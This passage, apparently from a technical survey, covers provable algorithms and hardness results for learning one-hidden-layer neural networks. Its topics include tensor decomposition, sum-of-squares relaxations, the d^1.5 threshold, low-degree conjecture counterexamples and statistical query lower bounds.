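This loss can have bad local minima. In Ge and colleagues' ReLU experiments, stochastic gradient descent failed to recover the teacher's weights even with fresh examples at every step and no noise. They then kept only the second-order and fourth-order terms, which amounts to training a network with a quartic activation, roughly −0.017z⁴ + 0.30z² − 0.25, on the ReLU teacher's labels. With this change, gradient descent found the teacher's weights from random starting points, although nobody had proved that it always would.

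To obtain a proof, they designed another loss, G, which uses only fourth-order information. For a teacher with perpendicular weight vectors, G has three parts:

- The first adds αᵢ\*(uᵢ\*ᵀuⱼ)²(uᵢ\*ᵀuₗ)² over all teacher neurons i and all pairs of different trained neurons j and l. It penalises two trained neurons that respond to the same teacher neuron.
- The second subtracts a small multiple of αᵢ\*(uᵢ\*ᵀuⱼ)⁴, which rewards alignment with a single teacher neuron.
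- The third keeps the trained weight vectors close to length 1.

Suppose the teacher has weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and output weights of 1. Up to a constant factor, the first part of G equals 2 if both trained neurons copy (1, 0) and zero if they copy different teacher neurons. The teacher's unknown weights affect G only through averages of y times known polynomials in x, so examples are enough to estimate G and its gradient.

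Ge and colleagues proved that every local minimum of G is global and matches the teacher's weight vectors up to order, sign and a small change in length. Stochastic gradient descent therefore finds these vectors in polynomial time, and regression then gives the output weights. A modified loss handles weight vectors that are linearly independent but not perpendicular. The theorem requires Gaussian inputs, at most d neurons and positive output weights. The activation's fourth Hermite coefficient must also be non-zero, which rules out quadratic and cubic activations.

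Gao and colleagues replaced the Gaussian polynomials in G with the fourth-order score function of a general density and proved the same property. When they estimated the score from data, minimizing the new loss recovered a teacher network with two inputs and two neurons, both for Gaussian inputs and for inputs from a mixture of two Gaussians. Training with the original G got stuck on the mixture.

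Their larger test, with 50 inputs and 50 ReLU neurons, is weaker evidence than it appears. The inputs were independent Laplace variables, and the formula given for the fourth-order score is the fourth tensor power of the vector of signs of x. This formula ignores the density's sharp peak at zero, where the derivatives do not exist in the ordinary sense. The teacher's weight vectors were the coordinate axes and its output weights were all 1. For that teacher, the average of y times the formula is the same as if every label were 25, so it contains no information about the weights. The coordinate axes are already special in the input distribution, which alone could explain why training found them.

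### Results with fewer assumptions

Later algorithms removed some of these assumptions, mostly for ReLU networks. Borsoi and colleagues describe a method by Ge, Kuditipudi, Li and Wang that does not require knowing the input density. Its only assumption about the inputs is that x and −x are equally likely, but the network must have no biases and as many outputs as neurons. Under these conditions, ordinary moments of the inputs and labels up to order four determine the weights.

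In 2021, Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan gave a polynomial-time algorithm that handles ReLU neurons with biases when the inputs are Gaussian. Earlier methods did not handle both ReLU and biases, according to *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023). The algorithm still requires a non-degenerate weight matrix, but a small random perturbation typically makes any weight matrix non-degenerate.

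Algorithms that avoid this condition have needed other conditions. *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (2023) lists two alternatives, either positive output weights and a limit on the number of neurons, or a constant number of neurons. The second comes from *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (2023), whose algorithm allows output weights of both signs and nearly dependent weight vectors but runs in polynomial time only if m is fixed. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the unrestricted problem is hard even for Gaussian inputs, so under those assumptions some restriction is necessary.

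For networks with positive output weights and target accuracy ε, the best running time known in 2020 grew with the number of neurons m as (m/ε) raised to a power of order (log m)². *Implicit High-Order Moment Tensor Estimation and Learning Latent Variable Models* (2024) improved on this by working with high-order moment tensors without writing them out.

*Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (Zheng, October 2026) gives an algorithm that learns networks without biases using polynomially many examples and arithmetic operations. It works however close together the weight vectors are. It also handles labels that no such network produces, with an error bound that grows with the distance from the labels' average to the nearest network.

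This last result mainly guarantees accurate prediction, and the learned network may have up to m + min(m, d) neurons, which is 20 for a teacher with ten inputs and ten neurons. Predicting accurately can be much easier than finding the teacher's neurons. For example, if two cubic neurons have unit weight vectors one degree apart, the mean squared difference between their outputs under Gaussian inputs is about 0.05% of the mean square of either output, so a learner can merge them and lose almost no accuracy. To tell them apart, NN-LIFT's bound requires more than 500 billion times as many examples as for a perpendicular pair.

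## Can the hierarchy recover more neurons than inputs?

Jennrich's algorithm and NN-LIFT need linearly independent weight vectors, so with ten inputs they can recover at most ten neurons, although a cubic function can determine the weights of up to 21. If the weight vectors are random, the Lasserre hierarchy leads to polynomial-time algorithms that can recover more neurons than inputs from the tensor T of a cubic network, up to about d^1.5 ignoring logarithmic factors.

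### Why diagonalisation stops at d neurons

Jennrich's algorithm finds the weight vectors as eigenvectors of a d-by-d matrix, which has at most d linearly independent eigenvectors. Products of weights have more room. The array u^⊗2 has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, so with ten inputs as many as 55 such arrays can be linearly independent. For example, the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are dependent, but their arrays are not, because only the third has non-zero entries off the diagonal:

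```
[ 1  0 ]   [ 0  0 ]   [ 1  1 ]
[ 0  0 ]   [ 0  1 ]   [ 1  1 ]
```

With the activation z⁶, Jennrich's algorithm could use this extra room directly. The network's tensor would be a sum of terms αⱼuⱼ^⊗6. Grouping the six indices in pairs turns it into a third-order tensor with components uⱼ^⊗2, and the algorithm only needs those components to be linearly independent. A cubic activation gives products of only three weights, so the longer products must come from another source.

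### Filling in the missing moments

Ma, Shi and Steurer (2016), in *Polynomial-time tensor decompositions with sum-of-squares*, obtain the sixth moments from a relaxation. Suppose that all output weights are 1 and all weight vectors u₁, …, uₘ have length 1. Then T/m contains the third moments of a distribution that picks one of the uⱼ uniformly at random. If we could find a distribution on the unit sphere with these third moments, and if only one such distribution existed, its sixth moments would be the average of the uⱼ^⊗6. Jennrich's algorithm could then recover the uⱼ from them.

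Finding such a distribution is intractable in general, so Ma and colleagues use an SDP to find a pseudo-distribution instead. They must then show that its sixth pseudo-moments are close to the true sixth moments. This requires a proof that the third moments nearly determine the higher ones, and the proof must also be valid for pseudo-expectations. In practice, this means a low-degree sum-of-squares proof.

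*Decomposing Overcomplete 3rd Order Tensors using Sum-of-Squares Algorithms* (Ge and Ma, 2015) shows that when the weight vectors are random, the network's output f(x) = (u₁ᵀx)³ + … + (uₘᵀx)³ is at most slightly above 1 on the unit sphere and comes close to 1 only near a weight vector. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the output at u₁ is 1 plus 999 terms of random sign, whose sum is typically about 0.12 in size. At a random point on the sphere, no term is large, so the output is typically about 0.12 in size.

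The relaxation requires a proof of this that covers the whole sphere at once. Ge and Ma use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to bound f² by a polynomial of degree four, whose coefficients fit into a d² × d² matrix. Rearranging T itself into a d × d² matrix would not work, because such a matrix has rank at most d, however many neurons there are. Ge and Ma's certificate has degree 12 and shows that f is at most 1 plus a term of order m/d^1.5, up to logarithmic factors. Ma and colleagues extend the argument to higher powers: if f(x) is close to 1, then so is (u₁ᵀx)⁶ + … + (uₘᵀx)⁶, again with an error that stays small only while m is well below d^1.5.

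### The entropy-like constraint

The last step is to extract the weight vectors from the pseudo-moments. It is easiest to see when the weight vectors are perpendicular. Draw a random Gaussian vector g and form the matrix

M = Ẽ[(gᵀx)xxᵀ].

For the true distribution, M is the average of (gᵀuⱼ)uⱼuⱼᵀ, so its eigenvectors are the weight vectors. M is also the random combination of slices that Jennrich's algorithm uses.

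An approximate solution can ruin these eigenvectors. Suppose we replace each of 1,000 perpendicular weight vectors uⱼ with uⱼ + 0.3w, rescaled to length 1, where w is a fixed unit vector. Each new vector is within roughly 17 degrees of the weight vector it replaces. But the errors all point the same way, and their combined contribution to M is usually larger than that of any single neuron. The leading eigenvector is then close to w, which is unrelated to the network.

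Ma and colleagues exclude such solutions by requiring the largest eigenvalue of Ẽ[xxᵀ] to be at most 1/m. The true distribution satisfies this with equality. In the shifted example, the average squared component along w is about 0.08, well above the limit of 0.001. The constraint is a substitute for maximising entropy, because it forces the solution to spread evenly over all directions that the data do not distinguish. This is unusual, since the intended solution of a relaxation is normally concentrated on a single point.

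The constraint also reduces the running time. Ge and Ma's algorithm reweights the pseudo-distribution by a high power of gᵀx until nearly all its weight lies near one neuron. This requires pseudo-moments of degree about log d and quasi-polynomial time, d^(O(log d)). Ma and colleagues' algorithm only needs one eigenvalue of M to be well separated from the others. This happens when g is unusually well aligned with one weight vector, which is rare, but a polynomial number of draws of g is enough.

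When there are more than d random neurons, the same procedure works on the arrays uⱼ^⊗2, which are nearly perpendicular. With 100 inputs, the inner product of two random unit vectors typically has magnitude about 0.1, and the inner product of their arrays is the square of that, about 0.01. But all the arrays share a component along the identity matrix, which the algorithm first projects out.

### Orthogonal, random and smoothed weights

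When the weight vectors are perpendicular, many older algorithms already work, but the hierarchy tolerates more noise. Ma and colleagues rearrange the error in T into a d × d² matrix and require only that its largest singular value be below a small constant. For d perpendicular neurons, a typical entry of T has size 1/d, and independent Gaussian noise of about that size gives a largest singular value of order 1. The algorithm therefore tolerates noise that is a constant fraction of a typical entry. This matters for training because any T estimated from noisy examples contains errors.

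For random unit vectors, the algorithm recovers up to d^1.5/(log d)^c neurons of a cubic network in polynomial time, for some constant c. The recovery is approximate, and the error bound grows as the number of neurons m approaches this limit.

The smoothed setting is the most general of the three. An adversary chooses the weight vectors, and then each receives a small random perturbation. Ma and colleagues can recover up to d²/10 neurons in this setting, but they need a fourth-order tensor, such as the one from the activation z⁴. Their method makes an earlier algorithm, FOOBI, robust to noise. When the tensor is rearranged as a matrix with d² rows, its columns span the same space as the arrays uⱼ^⊗2, but this doesn't identify the arrays themselves. FOOBI finds them by searching the space for arrays of rank one. For the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the space consists of the diagonal matrices,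 and the only ones of rank one are multiples of the two arrays we want.

For the general proof, suppose x^⊗2 = c₁u₁^⊗2 + … + cₘuₘ^⊗2. Multiplying this equation by itself expresses x^⊗4 as a sum of terms cᵢcⱼuᵢ^⊗2 ⊗ uⱼ^⊗2. Swapping the second and third indices leaves x^⊗4 unchanged but turns each term into cᵢcⱼ(uᵢ ⊗ uⱼ)^⊗2. Subtracting one expression from the other leaves only the terms with i ≠ j. If the differences uᵢ^⊗2 ⊗ uⱼ^⊗2 − (uᵢ ⊗ uⱼ)^⊗2 are linearly independent, every product cᵢcⱼ with i ≠ j must be zero, so at most one coefficient is non-zero. Ma and colleagues turn this into a sum-of-squares proof that holds despite small errors in the space.

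The fourth-order theorem covers output weights of different sizes, because the weight vectors can have any length, but it does not cover negative output weights. For cubic activations, no comparable smoothed result was known in 2016, even for d^1.01 neurons.

### Faster algorithms

These guarantees have little bearing on problems of realistic size. With 100 inputs, a moment matrix that contains sixth pseudo-moments has 176,851 rows, and the one that Ge and Ma's certificate requires has 1.7 billion.

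Hopkins, Schramm and colleagues (2016), in *Fast spectral algorithms from sum-of-squares proofs*, avoid solving the SDP. They identify the matrix that makes the sum-of-squares proof work, build it directly from T, and compress it to a much smaller matrix whose leading eigenvector still carries the information. Finding one neuron takes about d^3.26 operations, only slightly more than reading T's d³ entries. However, the method handles only up to about d^(4/3) neurons rather than d^1.5, or 464 instead of 1,000 when d = 100. A later spectral method reached d^1.5, according to Wein (2022), in *Average-Case Complexity of Tensor Decomposition for Low-Degree Polynomials*.

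### Exact recovery with a certificate

Computing the nuclear norm of a tensor is NP-hard in the worst case. For random tensors, Kivva and Potechin (2021), in *Exact nuclear norm, completion and decomposition for random overcomplete tensors*, prove that an SDP based on degree-four sums of squares computes it exactly, with high probability, for up to d^1.5 components, again ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that the decomposition with the smallest total weight is then unique and has the fewest possible terms, so minimising the nuclear norm finds the same components as minimising the rank.

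The proof relies on a dual certificate, a tensor A that plays the same role as the polynomial q in the earlier example of x₁²x₂. A must have inner product 1 with each component and at most 1 with every other unit rank-one term. The sum of the components is the obvious candidate, but it satisfies these conditions only approximately, which is enough to estimate the norm but not to identify the components exactly. Kivva and Potechin add small corrections that make each component an exact maximum, then show that the SDP can verify the upper bound.

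The algorithm doesn't need the number of components as input, and the weights can differ by exponentially large factors. Previous algorithms for this range required nearly equal weights, which in a network would mean output weights of nearly equal size.

The theorem does not cover networks, however, because it assumes that the three vectors in each term of the tensor λ₁u₁ ⊗ v₁ ⊗ w₁ + … are independent, and a cubic neuron uses the same vector three times. Kivva and Potechin believe the result also holds in that case, but proving it would take a separate analysis. The same distinction affects the accuracy of the earlier methods. Ge and Ma state that a local search can refine their rough solution to any precision, but Kivva and Potechin point out that the analysis behind that search assumes independent factors.

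The SDP can also recover the whole tensor from about m·d^1.5 randomly chosen entries, times logarithmic factors. With 100 inputs and ten neurons, that is on the order of 10,000 entries out of a million. This suggests how low rank might reduce the data needed for training, but each training example gives a mixture of all the entries of T rather than a single entry. The matrix in the SDP has d² + d rows, which is 4,970 rows for the largest experiments, where d = 70.

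### The gap to uniqueness

With d = 100 inputs, a cubic function determines generic weights for up to 1,716 neurons, while d^1.5 is 1,000. With ten inputs, d^1.5 exceeds the number of neurons that the function determines. The uniqueness limit grows like d²/6, so it clearly exceeds d^1.5 only for larger networks. These numbers are only illustrative, because the theorems about random tensors leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

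| Inputs d | d^(4/3) | d^1.5 | Neurons determined by a cubic function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 32 | 21 |
| 100 | 464 | 1,000 | 1,716 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 31,623 | 167,166 |
| 10,000 | 215,443 | 1,000,000 | 16,671,666 |

Wein gives evidence that no fast algorithm can close this gap. In his model, the weight vectors have random entries of +1 or −1. One neuron has output weight 1 + δ and the others have output weight 1, so that an algorithm can tell which neuron to estimate. The task is to find that neuron's weight vector, and Wein asks what degree a polynomial in the entries of T needs to estimate it.

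For a cubic activation, if the number of neurons m grows more slowly than d^1.5, where d is the number of inputs, a polynomial of degree proportional to log d estimates the weights with an error that tends to zero. If m grows faster than d^1.5, then for some c > 0 every polynomial of degree up to dᶜ does no better than always estimating zero. For an activation of degree k, the threshold is d^(k/2).

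This theorem covers only polynomials, not all algorithms. However, polynomials of degree about log d can imitate many standard methods, including most spectral ones, and for many similar problems they succeed in the same range as the best known fast algorithms. Wein presents the result as evidence of hardness only when there is noise, because without noise there is an easy way to find the stronger neuron for any m. If δ = 0.1 and T is known exactly, every entry of T is an integer plus or minus 0.1, and the sign of the 0.1 gives the corresponding entry of u₁^⊗3. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation well above 1 makes this method fail.

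### Counterexamples to the low-degree conjecture

In 2018 Samuel Hopkins proposed a precise version of the belief that low-degree polynomials are as good as any fast algorithm. He conjectured that, for a problem of size n, if polynomials of degree slightly above log n cannot distinguish purely random data from data with a hidden structure, then no polynomial-time algorithm can. The conjecture requires the structure to look the same under any relabelling. It also requires a constant fraction of the data to be replaced by noise, which rules out tricks like reading the exact decimals of the data.

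*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) refuted a broader form of the conjecture, which links higher degrees to longer running times. It hides an error-correcting code in a random graph so that the code can't be detected even with polynomials of degree close to n, although an algorithm finds it in time n^(O(log n)). The polynomial-time version remained open until July 2026, when *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) disproved it.

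In Mao's graphs, any set of edges up to any fixed power of log n in size looks exactly like a series of fair coin flips. The test picks about √n vertices and records each one's connections to a few reference vertices as a list of zeros and ones. It then adds products of these bits to each list and checks whether the longer lists are linearly dependent modulo 2. They are almost always independent for a purely random graph but dependent for Mao's graphs, even at a low level of noise, because enough of the lists contain no noise. The test runs in time proportional to the size of the graph, and the construction extends to symmetric tensors.

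Other counterexamples relax one of the conjecture's conditions. In *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller*, Błasiok, Lou and colleagues (2026) solve in polynomial time a noisy problem that should take exponential time according to low-degree predictions, but their construction lacks the symmetry the conjecture requires. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026) gives another example with real-valued data.

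None of this affects Wein's theorem, and Hopkins's conjecture never directly covered tensor decomposition, where the task is to estimate weights rather than detect a structure. The counterexamples do weaken the inference from "polynomials fail" to "every fast algorithm fails". They all exploit special structure, and nobody has found comparable structure in a noisy tensor with random weight vectors. But there is also no accepted rule for recognising which problems have such structure. Mao suggests excluding problems whose algebraic structure remains easy to detect after noise is added, but leaves open how to define such structure. Tang, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Statistical and Computational Limits for Cumulant Tensor Inference*, already assume a low-degree conjecture only for their own model. The threshold d^1.5 is therefore well supported as the limit of known methods, but less well supported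 as a limit on all fast algorithms.

### Generic weight vectors

All the algorithms that reach d^1.5 components depend on the fact that random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, which trained weight vectors need not be. *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings* (Kothari, Moitra and Wein, 2024) instead handles generic components, meaning all choices except a set of measure zero. Its limit is much lower, just under 2d components, but it was the first to exceed 3d/2, the limit of Kruskal's classical uniqueness theorem.

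The method rearranges T into a larger matrix, with repeated entries and changes of sign, so that the rank of the matrix gives the number of components. The simplest version has 3d rows, and each component adds 2 to the rank, so it works for at most 3d/2 components. Larger versions raise this limit slowly towards 2d. With d = 100, a matrix with 12,600 rows works for up to 180 components, but 190 components require more than nine million rows.

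Kothari and colleagues also prove that no rearrangement of this type can recover more than 2d components. Even if each entry of the matrix is a polynomial of fixed degree in the entries of T, a natural version of the approach recovers at most a constant times d. They conclude that generic components may be fundamentally harder to recover than random ones. Fourth-order tensors show no such difference, since existing algorithms already recover a constant times d² generic components.

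Two further assumptions limit what this result implies for network training. The algorithm requires exact knowledge of T, and its robustness to noise is unknown. The theorem also concerns generic components, each with three separate vectors. The symmetric tensors of cubic networks form a set of measure zero among these, so the theorem doesn't automatically apply to them.

### Networks that transform noise

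Sum-of-squares methods can also recover a network from samples of its outputs alone. Some generative models produce data, such as images, by feeding random noise through a network. *Learning Polynomial Transformations* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies the case where the noise x is a standard Gaussian vector with d entries and each of C outputs is a polynomial in x.

With quadratic activations, output a is xᵀQₐx for some symmetric matrix Qₐ. Since rotating Gaussian noise does not change its distribution, the samples can determine the matrices only up to one rotation shared by all of them. Learning the network here means finding the matrices up to that rotation rather than finding individual neurons, because each Qₐ has many decompositions.

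The averages of products of outputs give traces of products of these matrices. The covariance of outputs a and b is 2·tr(QₐQ_b), and the corresponding third-order quantity is 8·tr(QₐQ_bQ_c). Second-order information alone cannot always distinguish outputs that no rotation turns into each other. For example, x₁² + x₂² and x₁² − x₂² are not related by a rotation, but both have variance 4. Their third-order quantities are 16 and 0.

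Recovering the matrices from these traces is known as tensor ring decomposition. If all the matrices are diagonal, tr(QₐQ_bQ_c) is a sum of products of three diagonal entries, and the problem reduces to ordinary third-order tensor decomposition. Chen and colleagues solve the general problem in two stages:

1. The traces tr(QₐQ_b) are the inner products of the matrices, regarded as vectors with d² entries. They determine these vectors up to a rotation in d² dimensions, which leaves far more freedom than a rotation of the d noise variables.
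2. A relaxation searches for a rotation that also matches the third-order traces. Chen and colleagues give a sum-of-squares proof that every such rotation comes from rotating the noise variables, so a solution of the relaxation leads back to the matrices.

The guarantee holds in the smoothed setting, where a small Gaussian perturbation is added to every entry of the matrices. If d is at most √C, up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm learns the matrices to any accuracy ε from a number of samples polynomial in d and 1/ε. The running time is also polynomial and proportional to C. With 10,000 outputs, the bound on d allows on the order of 100 noise variables. This bound is natural because each matrix has about d²/2 distinct entries, and the proof needs enough independent views of them. Some such assumption is necessary, since Chen and colleagues show that learning the parameters takes exponentially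 many samples in the worst case, even with a single output.

They prove a similar result for activations of any fixed odd degree k, provided that each output combines only a fixed number ℓ of neurons. Surprisingly, second-order information is enough here. It again leaves a rotation in a very large space undetermined, but most such rotations would raise the rank of low-rank tensors. The result allows at most about C^(c/(kℓ)) noise variables, where c is an unspecified constant. If c were 1, a cubic network with two neurons per output would need about a million outputs to handle ten noise variables. However, the result gives more information about the weights than in the quadratic case, since a cubic tensor of such low rank generically determines its neurons.

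## What is provably out of reach?

All the fitting guarantees so far restrict the activation, the penalty and the width, and all the recovery guarantees restrict the inputs and the teacher's weights. Hardness results show what can go wrong without such restrictions. Most rule out every fast algorithm, assuming some widely believed conjecture, but the d^1.5 threshold and the lower bounds on the order of the Lasserre hierarchy limit only particular methods.

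### Fitting an arbitrary dataset

A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. It is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. In 1988 Blum and Rivest proved that training is NP-complete even for a network with two hidden neurons and one output neuron, as Lee (2026) recounts in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*. Their neurons apply a step function, which jumps from one value to another at a threshold. Lee proves that computing the fewest neurons with which two hidden ReLU layers can approximate a given target is NP-hard, even with a single input.

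Early hardness proofs for ReLU networks needed data with many inputs, which left open whether training is easier on low-dimensional data. Arora and colleagues gave an algorithm for networks with one hidden layer whose running time grows like 2^m·N^(dm), and asked whether a time polynomial in both N and m is possible when d is fixed. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2024) proved that training is NP-hard even with two inputs.

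Their proof uses the fact that, for two-dimensional inputs, each ReLU neuron bends the network's graph along a line. Four neurons with parallel lines can form what Froese and Hertrich call a levee, a ridge that rises from 0 to 1, stays level and falls back to 0. For a list of k prescribed angles, they construct a set of 31 + 2(k − 1) data points that four neurons can fit only with a levee at one of those angles. This turns the choice of real-valued weights into a choice among k angles. The full dataset combines many such sets so that a network of the given width fits it exactly if and only if a certain logical formula has a solution.

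Deciding whether the error can be zero is hard, so approximating the minimum error within a constant factor is hard too. An algorithm with that guarantee would have to return zero error whenever zero is possible. The theorem does not rule out getting within a small additive error of the minimum.

This result does not apply to polynomial activations of fixed degree. A cubic polynomial in two inputs has only ten coefficients, so ten cubic neurons with biases can represent every such polynomial, and regression solves the training problem at that width or above. A narrower network has at most 36 weights, and known algorithms decide polynomial systems with a fixed number of unknowns in polynomial time, although they are far too slow to use. When the number of inputs grows, however, fitting even a single quadratic neuron is NP-hard, and so is training quadratic networks with weight decay.

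### Problems that may lie beyond NP

The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether a given list of polynomial equations and inequalities has a common real solution. The class ∃R contains every problem that reduces to it in polynomial time. This includes all of NP, because the equation x² = x restricts a variable to 0 or 1. It also includes training a polynomial network to a squared error of at most γ, because that condition is a polynomial inequality in the weights.

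Researchers believe that ∃R is larger than NP, although nobody has proved it. They believe this because a short list of digits cannot always serve as a certificate that a system of equations has a solution. For example, the equations x₁ = 2, x₂ = x₁², x₃ = x₂² and so on have a single solution, in which x₃₁ has more than a billion binary digits. Other systems have only irrational solutions.

Froese and Hertrich report a 2023 theorem by Bertschinger and colleagues that training a ReLU network with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs is complete for ∃R, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that class. With one output, an exact fit has a short certificate, because the hidden weights can absorb the size of each output weight and leave only its sign. The certificate lists these signs and which neurons are active on each example. Given this list, the network's output is linear in the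 remaining unknowns, so linear programming can find them. This argument fails with two outputs because the hidden weights cannot absorb both of a neuron's output weights.

### Many layers of polynomial neurons

The ∃R-completeness result concerns training with exact real weights, but computers store weights with finitely many digits. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Why ReLU?*, study training when the weights must be rational numbers whose total length is at most a fixed polynomial in the size of the problem. With one hidden layer, this problem is in NP, because a computer can calculate the loss of any proposed weights exactly in polynomial time. With many layers, it is NP-complete for ReLU but #P-hard for every polynomial activation of degree two or more with rational coefficients.

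The class #P consists of counting problems, such as finding how many assignments satisfy a logical formula. The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of ever larger classes built on NP. If a #P-hard problem were in NP, the hierarchy would collapse to its second level, which few researchers expect.

The proof starts from the fact that polynomial neurons can multiply. For the square activation, xy = ½[(x + y)² − x² − y²]. Other activations first have to produce a square, which they can do by combining shifted copies of themselves. For cubic neurons,

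z² = −(11/18)z³ + (z + 1)³ − ½(z + 2)³ + (1/9)(z + 3)³.

With this formula for each of the three squares, 12 cubic neurons can multiply two numbers. A deep network can therefore compute any arithmetic circuit, meaning any sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications. Repeated squaring can make a circuit's result far too long to write out, and Allender and colleagues proved in 2009 that finding a specified digit of such a result is #P-hard.

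To turn this into a training problem, Doron-Arad and Mossel add examples that force the weights to carry out a given circuit's computation. The remaining examples use an unusual loss, which is 0 when a specified binary digit of the output is 1, and 1 when that digit is 0. Anyone who knows the lowest achievable loss can therefore work out the digit.

The difficulty in this argument comes almost entirely from evaluating the loss, because the added examples leave essentially one candidate network. A better optimisation method, convex or not, would therefore not help. If every neuron rounds its output to a moderate number of digits, as real hardware does, evaluating the network takes polynomial time. Without rounding, the theorem holds even if every intermediate value stays below a fixed constant, because the digits that are hard to compute then lie far to the right of the binary point.

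For the standard hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf(x)) with labels of +1 or −1, Doron-Arad and Mossel obtain a weaker result. They make the network compute 2n − 1, where the integer n is the circuit's result, so the loss is 0 if n is positive and at least 2 otherwise. Nobody has shown that deciding whether n is positive is #P-hard. The evidence that it is hard depends on an algebraic conjecture about factoring polynomials and the assumption that randomised algorithms cannot solve all of NP quickly. The hinge-loss argument is also a sketch, and it assumes that the added examples still fix the weights. In the main proof they do so because the loss penalises every deviation, whereas the hinge loss is zero for any output beyond the margin.

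They prove that, even with ordinary squared error, finding a specified digit of a single partial derivative is #P-hard for a deep polynomial network with one input and one output. *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely* (Doron-Arad, 2024) had earlier argued that training deep networks lies outside NP even when every weight is −1, 0 or 1, but that proof needed special activations that multiply and divide.

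Deep ReLU networks avoid the problem because multiplying by a fixed weight only adds digits, so the length of a number grows roughly in proportion to the depth, whereas squaring doubles it at every layer. Shallow polynomial networks also avoid it, because one activation of degree k makes the numbers only about k times longer. The result therefore does not affect any of the guarantees for networks with one hidden layer.

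### Teachers that tensor methods cannot see

These proofs use contrived datasets, but in 2020 two groups showed that learning can remain hard for a large family of methods even when the inputs are Gaussian. *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2020) constructs teacher networks whose low-order moment tensors are all zero.

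Take eight ReLU neurons whose weight vectors are unit vectors in a plane, 45 degrees apart, with output weights alternating between 1 and −1. Opposite vectors have the same output weight, and max(0, z) + max(0, −z) = |z|, so the network computes

f(x) = |x₁| + |x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|/√2 − |x₁ − x₂|/√2.

The average of y times the score function of order p is proportional to the sum of the terms αⱼuⱼ^⊗p. For odd p, opposite neurons cancel. For p = 2, the sum corresponds to the polynomial

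x₁² + x₂² − (x₁ + x₂)²/2 − (x₁ − x₂)²/2 = 0.

The first nonzero tensor has order four and corresponds to ½(x₁⁴ − 6x₁²x₂² + x₂⁴). A method that uses only orders two and three, as NN-LIFT does, would find only sampling noise, however many examples it had. With 16 neurons spaced 22.5 degrees apart, all tensors below order eight vanish.

The learner does not know which plane contains the weight vectors, and a high-dimensional space has a huge number of nearly perpendicular planes. Suppose no unit vector in one plane has an inner product above 0.01 with a unit vector in another. Then the correlation between the corresponding teachers is at most 0.01⁴ = 10⁻⁸ for eight neurons and 0.01⁸ = 10⁻¹⁶ for 16.

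The theorem applies to algorithms that use the data only through correlational statistical queries. In each query, the algorithm chooses a bounded function q and receives the average of y·q(x), up to some error. When many teachers are nearly uncorrelated, any one q can correlate noticeably with only a few of them, so the answer is close to zero for almost all of them. To learn m neurons to within a small constant error, the algorithm needs either exponentially many queries (2 to some power of d) or a query answered to within d^(−cm) for some constant c. Estimating an average that accurately from examples requires a sample size that grows like d to a power proportional to m.

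Gradient descent on the squared error fits the correlational query model when it estimates its gradients from random examples, because the gradient of (f(x) − y)² involves the label only through y times the derivative of f with respect to the weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes correlational queries as the natural model for such gradients. Tensor methods that average y times a score function also fit the model. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (2020) independently proves a similar bound and concludes that such bounds explain why earlier proofs had to restrict the weights.

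An algorithm outside this family can do much better on these teachers. If we square the labels, the average of y²(xxᵀ − I) equals the average of f² times the projection onto the hidden plane. We can then find the plane from a number of examples polynomial in d, which leaves a two-dimensional problem. Li and colleagues note more generally that correlational queries are weaker than several other natural methods. The bound is therefore strong evidence about gradient descent and tensor averages but weak evidence that the learning problem itself is hard.

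### Why fixed degree escapes

With the activation z² or z³, the same eight neurons compute the zero function. A polynomial network of degree k has no components above degree k, so if its moment tensors vanish up to that order, the whole network is zero. This is why Diakonikolas and colleagues exclude activations of degree lower than half the number of neurons.

With 2k neurons and the activation zᵏ, the construction gives a non-zero function, so the theorem applies and requires a number of examples that grows like d to a power proportional to k. This agrees with ordinary regression, which has to fit about dᵏ/k! coefficients. For fixed k, that number is polynomial in d, so regression can always learn to predict, even from noisy labels.

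### Positive output weights

The cancellation needs output weights of both signs. If all of them are positive, the second-order tensor of a ReLU teacher is a positive multiple of α₁u₁u₁ᵀ + … + αₘuₘuₘᵀ. This matrix cannot be zero, and its eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues span the same space as the weight vectors. In 2020, Diakonikolas and colleagues used this to reduce a problem with d inputs to one with m, but their search in the reduced problem took time exponential in m. Later algorithms for arbitrary weight vectors were faster, but their running time still grew faster than any polynomial in either m or 1/ε, where ε is the target error.

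In October 2026, Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time*, gave an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in d, m and 1/ε at once. Zheng had announced essentially the same result shortly before, in a paper that they say omits most of the proof details. To test whether a unit vector v lies close to a teacher neuron, their algorithm estimates

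α₁cosᵖθ₁ + … + αₘcosᵖθₘ

from the examples, where θⱼ is the angle between v and uⱼ and p is a large even number. At p = 100, a neuron 10 degrees away contributes about 0.2 times its output weight, while one 30 degrees away contributes less than a millionth. With positive output weights, no contribution can cancel another.

This algorithm needs only correlational queries, so the 2020 lower bounds rule out a simple extension to output weights of both signs. For such networks without biases, it is still open whether any algorithm runs in time polynomial in all three quantities.

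### Hardness from lattices

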